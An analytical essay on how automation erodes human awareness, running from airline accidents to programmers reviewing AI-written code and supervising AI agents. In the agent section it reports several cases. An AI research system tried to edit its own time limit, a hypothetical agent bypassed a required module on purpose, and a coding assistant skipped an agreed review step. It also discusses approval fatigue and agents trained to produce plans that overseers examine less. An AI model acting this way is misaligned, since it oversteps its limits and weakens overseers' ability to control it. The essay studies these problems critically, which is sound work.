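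The displays made identification harder. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought the readings back and set off the warning, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The flight director was also misleading. Its bars vanished and then reappeared with different guidance, a change neither pilot mentioned. Before the failure they had directed the pilot to hold altitude, but afterward they directed a climb, at first of 6,000 feet a minute and later of 1,400.

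Inadequate training is another strong explanation. Neither copilot had practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and they had done their stall exercises at low altitude, when they expected the warning. The evidence for fatigue is weaker. The BEA heard no signs of it on the voice recording, but couldn't find out how the crew had slept in Rio.

The BEA also blamed startle, the shock of a sudden and unexpected event. To judge how unusual the crew's reactions were, it studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed in the cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and the stall warning sounded on nine. The BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews had not identified the problem. Yet apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their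 altitude, so failing to use the procedure can't by itself explain the crash. The main difference was how long the pilot of flight 447 kept pulling up. Startle is a good explanation for the first pull, but as the BEA acknowledges, it is harder to explain why he continued.

In the minutes before the failure, the copilots had discussed the weather, changed course, slowed down and warned the cabin crew about turbulence, so they don't fit the usual picture of people out of the loop. The autopilot had not hidden the fault either, since the speed readings went wrong only a second or two before it disconnected. Automation more likely contributed by leaving them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude and by displaying misleading information once they had to.

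### Mode awareness and Eastern 401

The change in the flight director's goal is an example of a mode change. Most automation has several modes, each controlling different things. An autopilot might hold an altitude, climb at a chosen rate, or keep the nose where the pilot left it. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it controls and what it will do next, including when it will switch to another mode by itself. It is part of situation awareness (SA) and involves all three of Endsley's levels. A pilot has to read the mode label, understand what it means for the flight, and project what the aircraft will do.

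On 29 December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, lost track of an autopilot mode, a failure at the first level of situation awareness. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), they broke off a night landing at Miami because the light that confirms the nose wheel is down had not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to fix the light, whose bulbs had burnt out.

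As the captain told the second officer to go below and check the wheel, the aircraft dipped slightly. The NTSB thought he might have pushed the control column while turning to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was on, was enough to cancel altitude hold but leave the autopilot engaged. The autopilot would then keep the nose steady without correcting any loss of height. The only signs of the change were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the instrument panels. One or both pilots later reduced power, probably to control the speed, and the aircraft began to sink.

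A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but nobody mentioned it. About a minute later, a controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on the radar and asked the crew how things were "comin' along", but didn't mention the altitude. He knew the display could be wrong for a few sweeps. The first officer noticed that something had happened to the altitude 87 seconds after the chime, and the aircraft hit the Everglades seven seconds later. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash and two more died later.

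The NTSB named the crew's preoccupation with the light as the main reason they stopped watching the instruments. That could happen without automation, but if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would have had to keep returning to the controls and could not have spent four minutes on a jammed light fitting. Training probably contributed too. Eastern did not allow its pilots to use the mode that the autopilot had switched to, so they had little experience of how little pressure on the controls would change the aircraft's path.

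The NTSB ruled out two other explanations less convincingly. The two autopilots needed different forces to cancel altitude hold, so a push could have cancelled it while the first officer's panel still showed it as active, but only if the first autopilot was on. The NTSB concluded that the second one was on, though mainly from testimony about what pilots usually did. The captain also had a brain tumour that might have narrowed his peripheral vision. The NTSB discounted it because his family and colleagues had noticed no problem, although an expert had testified that people can adapt to such a loss without anyone noticing.

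### An autopilot that ran out of control

On China Airlines flight 006, the autopilot worked as designed, which hid how close the aircraft was to going out of control. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right-hand engine lost power. The stronger thrust on the left began to turn the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move it, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel left, and had to turn the wheel further as the aircraft slowed.

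Eventually the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft began to bank to the right. The captain, who was concentrating on the falling airspeed, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control, but everyone survived. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

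The flight path looked normal for several minutes, but the fault was only partly masked because the control wheel was turning steadily to the left. This cue was similar to the moving control column in van den Eijkel and colleagues' icing experiment. Most of the pilots who kept their hands on that column felt the problem coming, and a captain holding the wheel might have too.

Fatigue is a serious rival explanation, since the crew were ten hours into the flight and it was after two in the morning in Taipei, where they had started. According to Code7700, a website of aviation case studies, the NTSB discussed the captain's jet lag but did not list it as a cause, and was probably wrong to leave it out. A tired captain may look at fewer instruments, but a rested one dealing with a failing engine and falling speed may do the same, so this accident alone isn't enough to tell whether fatigue was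 responsible.

### Two autothrottles that left the power at idle

An autothrottle controls engine power, usually to maintain a chosen speed. In two accidents, it left the engines at idle while the crew expected it to maintain speed. The first was Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board.

According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 1,950 feet. The autothrottle relied on that altimeter and cut the power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot, using the working right altimeter, kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. The crew added power only when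 the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated just below 500 feet.

The speed display, the rising nose and the autothrottle's mode label all indicated a problem. But the aircraft had joined the descent path from above, so the crew expected low power while it lost height and speed. The power setting therefore looked right even though the reason for it was wrong. The pilots were also busy because they were finishing their landing checks late and the first officer was still in training on the route. According to Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951*, the approach was already unstable at 1,000 feet, where the crew should have abandoned it.

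The pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the right-hand autopilot was flying, so a crew could know that the altimeter was faulty and still not predict what the autothrottle would do. Clearer manuals might have helped crews predict this, but the pilots did not need to understand the fault to see that they were flying too slowly.

In the second accident, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. No sensor had failed. The NTSB's 2014 report found that the pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, was too high on the approach and selected the "flight level change" mode. The altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so this mode began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back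 to idle.

That put the autothrottle into "HOLD" mode, in which it stays on but leaves the levers where they are. The pilot believed it would still protect the speed, as it did in most other modes. This was a Level 2 failure of mode awareness, because reading the label correctly would not have helped him unless he also knew what it meant. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target. They realised at about 200 feet that the aircraft was low and slow, but did not try to climb away until it was below 100 feet.

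The NTSB's list of contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. It also included fatigue, weak supervision by the instructor and too little training in visual approaches. The misunderstood mode explains why the speed fell, but not why three pilots failed to check it sooner or delayed the climb. The misunderstanding may have made the poor monitoring more likely, because a pilot who expects a machine to maintain the speed has less reason to check it. But fatigue and weak supervision don't depend on automation, and either could have had the same effect.

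### How common are awareness problems in accidents?

In a 1995 analysis, Endsley searched investigators' accounts in NTSB reports on major American airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 for the kinds of error in her three-level classification. About 71% of the accidents involved human error, and 88% of those also involved a problem with situation awareness, or roughly 62% of all the accidents (0.71 × 0.88).

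The figure is good evidence that crews in accidents often missed or misunderstood something important. It is much weaker evidence of why, because the category is so broad. All five accidents described here would fall into it, although they involved a misread stall, an unnoticed mode, a compensating autopilot, a false altitude and a misunderstood mode. The figure also doesn't compare automated flights with manual ones, so it can't show that automation caused the problems.

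Endsley's 88% figure for SA errors in human-error accidents also doesn't measure how often pilots make similar errors on flights that end safely. Casner and Schooler's pilots missed a quarter of their altitude callouts in the simulator. The 88% figure would be strong evidence that SA errors are dangerous if only 1% of safe flights included one as serious as those in the accidents, but weak evidence if 80% did.

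Hindsight can also inflate the number of accidents attributed to lost awareness, and the attribution is circular if the crash is the only evidence that awareness was lost. The NTSB concluded that Eastern's crew did not hear the altitude chime, but the recording shows only that nobody commented on it or corrected the descent. The crew might have heard it and mistaken it for something else. The BEA tried to guard against hindsight by asking whether another crew would have responded the same way. It concluded that many would also have ignored the first brief stall warnings on flight 447, because crews on similar flights had found such warnings surprising or irrelevant.

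### The accidents that didn't happen

Even a perfect classification of accidents could not show that automation makes flying less safe, because it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident. The invented figures below show how omitting those flights can mislead.

| | Accidents per 10 million flights | Accidents involving lost awareness | Share involving lost awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
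| Less automation | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| More automation | 8 | 6 | 75% |

With more automation, the number of accidents involving lost awareness has fallen from eight to six, and the total number of accidents has fallen by more than half. Lost awareness now appears in a much larger share of accident reports because automation has prevented even more of the other accidents. With different figures, the share could also have risen if automation had made matters worse, so the share alone isn't enough to determine whether automation has helped.

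The Eastern crash led the NTSB to urge the Federal Aviation Administration to speed up its rule requiring ground proximity warnings, which might have prevented the crash. These warnings alert a crew when the aircraft is getting dangerously close to the ground. If a warning makes a distracted crew climb in time, there is no accident to investigate. The crew may file an incident report, but nobody can be sure that they would otherwise have crashed.

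Comparing accident rates per flight is better than counting causes, but newer aircraft usually differ in more than automation. They also tend to have better engines, navigation and weather radar, and their crews train differently, so any of these could explain a lower accident rate. A lower rate could also hide a new kind of accident that better design would prevent.

The most useful way to study takeovers is to compare flights that had the same failure, whether or not they crashed. The BEA's study of 13 other airspeed failures is a small example, but it included only flights with adequate records, and some crews may never have reported a brief failure that they handled well. With a fuller record of these failures, investigators could estimate how often crews recover and test whether recent hand flying or a clearer warning improves their chances.

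## Understanding text and code written by generative AI

A pilot whose autopilot has failed may have only seconds to work out what is happening, but someone correcting the output of generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, can usually stop and read it. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for code that gives customers a discount on orders of €100 or more. The code gives the discount only on orders above €100, and nobody notices until a customer who spent exactly €100 complains. The programmer then has to find and fix the mistake.

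### How reviewing differs from monitoring

A programmer who writes a rule with a €100 threshold by hand has to decide what happens at exactly €100, but one who asks a chatbot for the code can accept it without realising that there was a decision to make. This resembles Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, in which people who followed a computer's choices understood the situation less well than people who made the choices themselves. Programmers who review generated code can also become complacent about checking it.

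Other causes of the out-of-the-loop problem matter much less. The code stays the same while the reader's mind wanders, so they can reread it. The programmer can also test a suspicion safely by running the code on a €100 order, whereas a pilot may have to disconnect the autopilot to test theirs.

Situation awareness (SA) is an awkward term for what the programmer lacks. Knowledge of how the discount rule works stays true until somebody edits the code, so it is more like a mental model. If the shop's website were failing while customers were placing orders, the programmer would need SA too. The experiments so far have mostly tested people on material that doesn't change while they work.

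### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use a chatbot that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people working without AI ran into more errors and learned by resolving them.

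Screen recordings showed six ways of using the chatbot:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
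| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the whole group without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. The 69% is for the better half of the AI group, and the better half of the group without AI would also have scored above 67%, so the similar averages don't show that asking for explanations cancels the harm. People also chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn or better at it. The two people who scored 86% are too few to show that people can do better with AI than without it.

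The quiz covered the library in general, not the code each person had just produced. Someone could understand their own two short programs and still do badly on it, so the result is better evidence of reduced learning than of being unable to correct a particular program.

### Working on code that an AI helped to write

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 students on their own code after they built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built more accurate pages but did much worse on questions about them (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). They did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting how the page would behave if a piece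 of code changed, which is the closest of the four to Level 3 SA.

Students answered without seeing their code, apart from the snippets in the questions. Like SAGAT, this method penalises people for forgetting things they could look up. In a later task, students could see the code, and everyone had to add features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had earlier used the agent did slightly better, probably because they started from more accurate pages.

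Balepur and colleagues found that this advantage reversed when they compared students whose original pages were equally accurate. That comparison may be unfair to the agent's users, because a student who built an accurate page with the limited chatbot was probably a good programmer, whereas almost anyone could build one with the agent. The researchers adjusted for scores on a short background quiz, but the quiz can't capture every difference in ability.

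*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared code that people had written by hand, code they had produced with a chatbot, and code they had never seen. Each of the 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, worked on one small program of each kind. The experimenters then planted errors in the code, such as a reversed condition or a plus changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them.

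| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per error found, after adjustment | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found errors that people put down to remembering the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People were slower to find errors in AI-assisted code than in their own, but much faster than in unseen code. Time per error for AI-assisted code was only about a sixth of the way from self-written to unseen code ((41.6 − 32.5) ÷ (87.2 − 32.5) = 0.17). Writing by hand reduced time per error by an estimated 22% (confidence interval about 1% to 38%). Using AI shortened programming by ten minutes and lengthened the search for errors by about half a minute, but people also missed more errors.

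The experimenters planted the errors after participants had finished correct code, so someone who remembered the original could spot a change without understanding what the code did. In the discount example, the mistake was there from the start, and remembering the code would not help the programmer find it. Someone who had made the mistake by hand might even be slower to notice it than a newcomer. The experiment may therefore overstate how much writing the code helps people find real errors.

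In the comparison with unseen code, people had read the description of the unseen task but never tried to solve it, so part of the large gap may come from working on the problem rather than from seeing the code.

### Experiments that found no difference

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the application after working without Copilot and 48% after working with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.59).

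A study of 15 people could easily have missed a moderate loss of understanding. The fixed order may also have hidden such a loss, because students had already spent half an hour in the same application before they used Copilot. One student said that Copilot "made me feel out of the loop" by supplying whole functions without discussing the changes. Oertel and colleagues mention another small experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 participants, that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

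AI may also help people understand code when designers build it to explain. Qiao and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that AI can aid comprehension. The tool in that study attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Copilot's users could also have asked for explanations, but most used it to get the code written.

Among students using Copilot, those who understood the application best went back 4.7 times as often as the others to look at code after writing it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who kept more of the chatbot's code, or copied more of the task description into their requests, took longer to find each error. These patterns fit the idea that active involvement preserves understanding, but, as with the six patterns in Shen and Tamkin's study, the explanation may instead be that able or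 conscientious people both check more and understand more.

### Remembering an essay

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write short essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. After each session, the experimenters asked participants to quote a sentence from their essay without looking.

| Quoted a sentence correctly | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
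|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Session 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Session 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The large gap in the first session mostly disappeared once people expected the question, so ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to. Oertel and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues. People who handed part of a task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost vanished when they knew the test was coming. Expecting a test isn't always enough, however. Shen and Tamkin's programmers knew that a quiz would follow, but they were also told to work fast, and the AI group still did worse.

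Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that quoting a sentence is a weak test of understanding. A person can forget an essay's wording and still be able to defend its argument. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to summarise their main points, but did not report how well they did, which would have been more informative.

The study became famous for its recordings of brain activity. People using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how signals recorded at different points on the scalp are related. Stanković and colleagues object that the sample was too small for so many comparisons, and estimate that this design would need about 159 people. They could not tell how the researchers had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests, and they note that weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower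 motivation rather than less thought. The recordings are therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT's users understood their essays less well.

The claim of lasting harm is even weaker. In a fourth session, nine people who had been using ChatGPT worked without tools, and nine who had been using no tools started using ChatGPT. According to the results section, seven of the nine who gave up ChatGPT quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine who started using it. According to the abstract, however, those who started using it had better recall. If the results section is right, three sessions with ChatGPT did not stop most people from remembering what they later wrote for themselves.

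*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) provides better evidence about memory, because each of its 24 participants wrote short paragraphs both with ChatGPT and alone. Their recall of what they had written averaged 0.88 out of 1 for paragraphs written alone and 0.38 for those written with ChatGPT. The scoring gave credit for remembering the substance of a sentence as well as its wording.

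Participants also tried six modified chatbots. One that only asked questions raised recall to about 0.78. Another, which made people draft their own answer before it gave feedback and further ideas, did not reliably improve recall. Having to produce the final text may therefore help memory more than thinking about the question first. More time on the task can't be the whole explanation, because people remembered most when they wrote alone, even though they took longer with every modified chatbot.

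*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that after working with AI, participants were worse at remembering whether they or the chatbot had produced an idea or a passage. They did worst when AI had helped with only the ideas or only the writing, and they were overconfident. A writer correcting a text written with AI might skip a paragraph because they wrongly believe they thought it through.

### Lost awareness, less learning or someone else's work

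Shen and Tamkin's result is best described as reduced learning, because people finished knowing less about a library they might use again. Long-term skill decay can't explain it, since none of them had used the library before. Balepur and colleagues' students and Oertel and colleagues' participants knew less about a particular piece of code. Knowledge of a library or a piece of code stays valid, so none of these results is good evidence of lost SA in Endsley's sense. The results do support the broader idea behind passive processing, that people understand choices better when they make them themselves.

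The deficit might also arise simply because people are unfamiliar with work they didn't write. The unseen code in Oertel and colleagues' study can't settle this, because an AI wrote two of the three programs and the third came from a public library. One participant found the unseen code easier to follow than their own AI-assisted code and concluded that people write clearer code, but an AI had written both.

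A fairer comparison would have some programmers write the discount code by hand, some request it from an AI and check it, and others request it from a colleague and check it. All the code would contain the same mistake, which everyone would later have to find and correct. If the AI and colleague groups were equally slower than the group that wrote the code by hand, the cause would be delegation in general. If the AI group were slower than the colleague group, using AI would add a further problem, perhaps because people check its work less carefully or because its code is harder to read. Giving both groups identical code, but telling one that a colleague had written it, would separate those two explanations.

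The researchers should also ask some of the AI group to study the code for the ten minutes they saved. If this closed the gap, the remedy would be simple, though people under pressure to work fast might not use it.

An organisation that relies on AI-written code could be worse off even if that code turns out to be no harder to take over than a colleague's. A colleague can explain the choices made in their code, but if an AI writes the code and nobody studies it, there may be no one on the team who can. The need for such a person is likely to grow with the amount of code. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that took under an hour, and the chatbot in Oertel and colleagues' experiment never got one of the three small programs right at the first attempt. Current models make fewer mistakes and write far longer programs, so people will have to step in less often but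 will have much more to understand when they do.

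## Supervising AI agents that act over many steps

Suppose the programmer gives the €100 discount task to an AI agent instead of a chatbot. The agent reads the shop's code, decides which files to change, edits them, runs tests and publishes the result, possibly without asking any questions. The programmer now has to follow a changing situation as well as review code, so situation awareness (SA) is a more natural term for what they might lose.

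### What the supervisor has to track

Halfway through the job, the agent has edited the checkout page and the program that prints invoices, but has tested only the checkout. It is about to recalculate the totals of past orders, which the programmer never wanted it to do.

| What to track | State of the discount job | Level of SA |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has changed | The checkout and the invoices | 1 |
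| What it has checked | The checkout passed its tests, and the invoices are untested | 1, and 2 for what a pass establishes |
| The goal | A discount on new orders of €100 or more | 2, for whether the changes achieve it |
| The plan | Change the code, test it, update the stored orders | 2 and 3 |
| What comes next | Recalculating past orders, which will alter old bills | 3 |

A supervisor who knows an agent's plan may still be unable to predict its next step. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a gap between the goal a user sets, the agent's plan and what the agent does. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who had read only the plan would have expected it to stop.

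The three levels fit this work less well than they fit flying, partly because programmers can undo most of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, the single actions that agents take through other software. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent takes an average of two irreversible actions in 250 calls. Its supervisor can safely catch up on most of the work later, but has to know about those two before they happen. A SAGAT score averaged over random moments would hardly reflect whether the supervisor did.

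A cockpit also shows altitude in the same place on every flight, whereas an agent's supervisor has to work out what is happening from messages, logs and a "diff", which lists the lines of code added and removed. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that speeds up a product catalogue by querying the database directly, although the design requires every query to go through one module. The code passes its tests, and the query looks ordinary in the diff. The agent's record of its reasoning would show that it bypassed the module on purpose, but a reviewer with only the diff would have to remember the rule to notice the violation.

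Someone supervising several agents has to know how their work interacts. One agent might apply a discount before tax while another writes invoices that assume the discount comes after tax, and each change could look correct by itself. Air traffic controllers also follow many things at once, but one mental model of how aircraft fly covers them all, whereas agents working on different parts of a company's software have much less in common.

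### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The supervisors Sheridan and Hennessy described also planned, instructed and monitored, but these developers put most of their effort into planning and reviewing, and rarely watched the agent run.

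The developers had sensible reasons not to watch the agent work. They broke their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. Intervening halfway was also inefficient. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when given better information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Reviewing was harder, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers as "cognitively distant" from code they hadn't written. One who wanted to make a change as small as a font size spent quite a while working out how the code worked. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else. These difficulties resemble the out-of-the-loop problem, but another developer compared reading the agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting, which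 would apply equally to a colleague's code.

To save time, developers took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a project in which the first two shortcuts would have failed. Weber built an exam-grading system without writing any code by hand. The coding assistant skipped an agreed review step until Weber made that impossible. Several hundred passing tests missed a fault that let edits to one exam appear in another, and Weber found it by using the program.

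That is one project by one developer, and the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through, but they do show that developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on prototypes. This is roughly how a rational person would schedule checks, provided that they judge the risk correctly.

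### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether programmers notice when an agent's work needs closer checking. Their 36 participants knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, and could read the code, edit it, run it and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Each participant met three conditions twice:

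- With no defect, the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- With a silent defect, the code broke a less obvious requirement but still passed.
- With a visible failure, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

One silent defect was in a function that added up a customer's charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a €50 charge followed by a €50 refund would leave a balance of €50 instead of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but testing a charge and an equal refund would.

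Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The table shows how far they got in each case.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for anything specific to the task | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
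| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly everyone checked something. Those who missed the defect usually did so because they never ran a test that could expose it. In Endsley's terms, they lacked Level 1 information, but to get it they first had to understand which requirement was at risk.

Participants could apparently tell how thoroughly they had checked, but not whether they had checked enough. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left the defect in, and they were barely more confident when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

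They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have led them to catch the defects they missed.

The visible failures may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people were in the group with the intervening task. Fading alertness alone also wouldn't explain so large a drop. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round caught 39% of silent defects, so if alertness had simply worn off, the group of six should have caught about four of 11. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper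 gives a combined rate of 40% for the two groups, which would be 14 of 35, but 12 and 1 make 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.14 on Fisher's exact test).

The overall detection rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 tasks, but only 1 of 12 noticed that a timetable program was merging back-to-back classes. The six beginners caught fewer defects (17%) than the seven advanced programmers (57%), while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason.

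Every participant had to use the agent, so the study can't measure how much being out of the loop hurts performance. People who write a timetable program by hand also forget about back-to-back classes. A group that wrote the same functions by hand would show how many such mistakes people make and catch in their own work. To compare detection alone, researchers could plant defects in both groups' finished code, as Oertel and colleagues did.

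### Approving and interrupting

Many agents ask permission before they act, which is meant to keep a person involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked about each action by default, though users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

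Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and step in when something goes wrong. That would make them more like people supervising an autopilot than people who have stopped paying attention. But users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing. The interruption rate would therefore probably rise as users gave up approvals, even if they became no more watchful. Comparing only sessions without approvals would be fairer. Heavy users may also have differed from other users from the start.

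Users also interrupt for different reasons, so a high interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that they catch many errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, too short for anyone to lose much situation awareness. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and these turns are a better guide to what happens as people give agents bigger jobs.

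People who answer many requests for permission may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. Users may reject plans more often because a plan comes once, before the work, and gives them something to disagree with, though a rejection may reflect a preference rather than a mistake in the plan.

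Anthropic also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't be the main problem, however, because about 83% approved the dangerous command even early on. Testers may have expected every request to be safe or not understood the command. They also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had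 an interest in showing that people perform badly. The exact rate may not apply to programmers protecting their own work, but the experiment is good evidence that a permission request does not ensure anyone has considered the action.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse with time because supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to do it. On their account, agents produce more than people can follow, so supervisors approve without thinking, lose track of the work and gradually lose the skill to judge it. Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others.

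| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Supervisors approve agents' actions too readily | Users' own accounts and the interviews with developers; the experiment with paid testers is stronger |
| They lose awareness of what the agent is doing | Mostly analogy with Endsley's and Bainbridge's work on older automation |
| Their skills and judgement fade | Mostly studies of other automation and of AI in other tasks |
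| Agents trained on their approvals become harder to oversee | Conjecture, based partly on chatbots that flatter their users |

The last claim describes a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without examining it. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent to produce more plans like it, which the next supervisor examines even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and whether it occurs depends on what developers reward. Rewarding the agent for correct refunds, measured independently, would do less to encourage persuasive plans.

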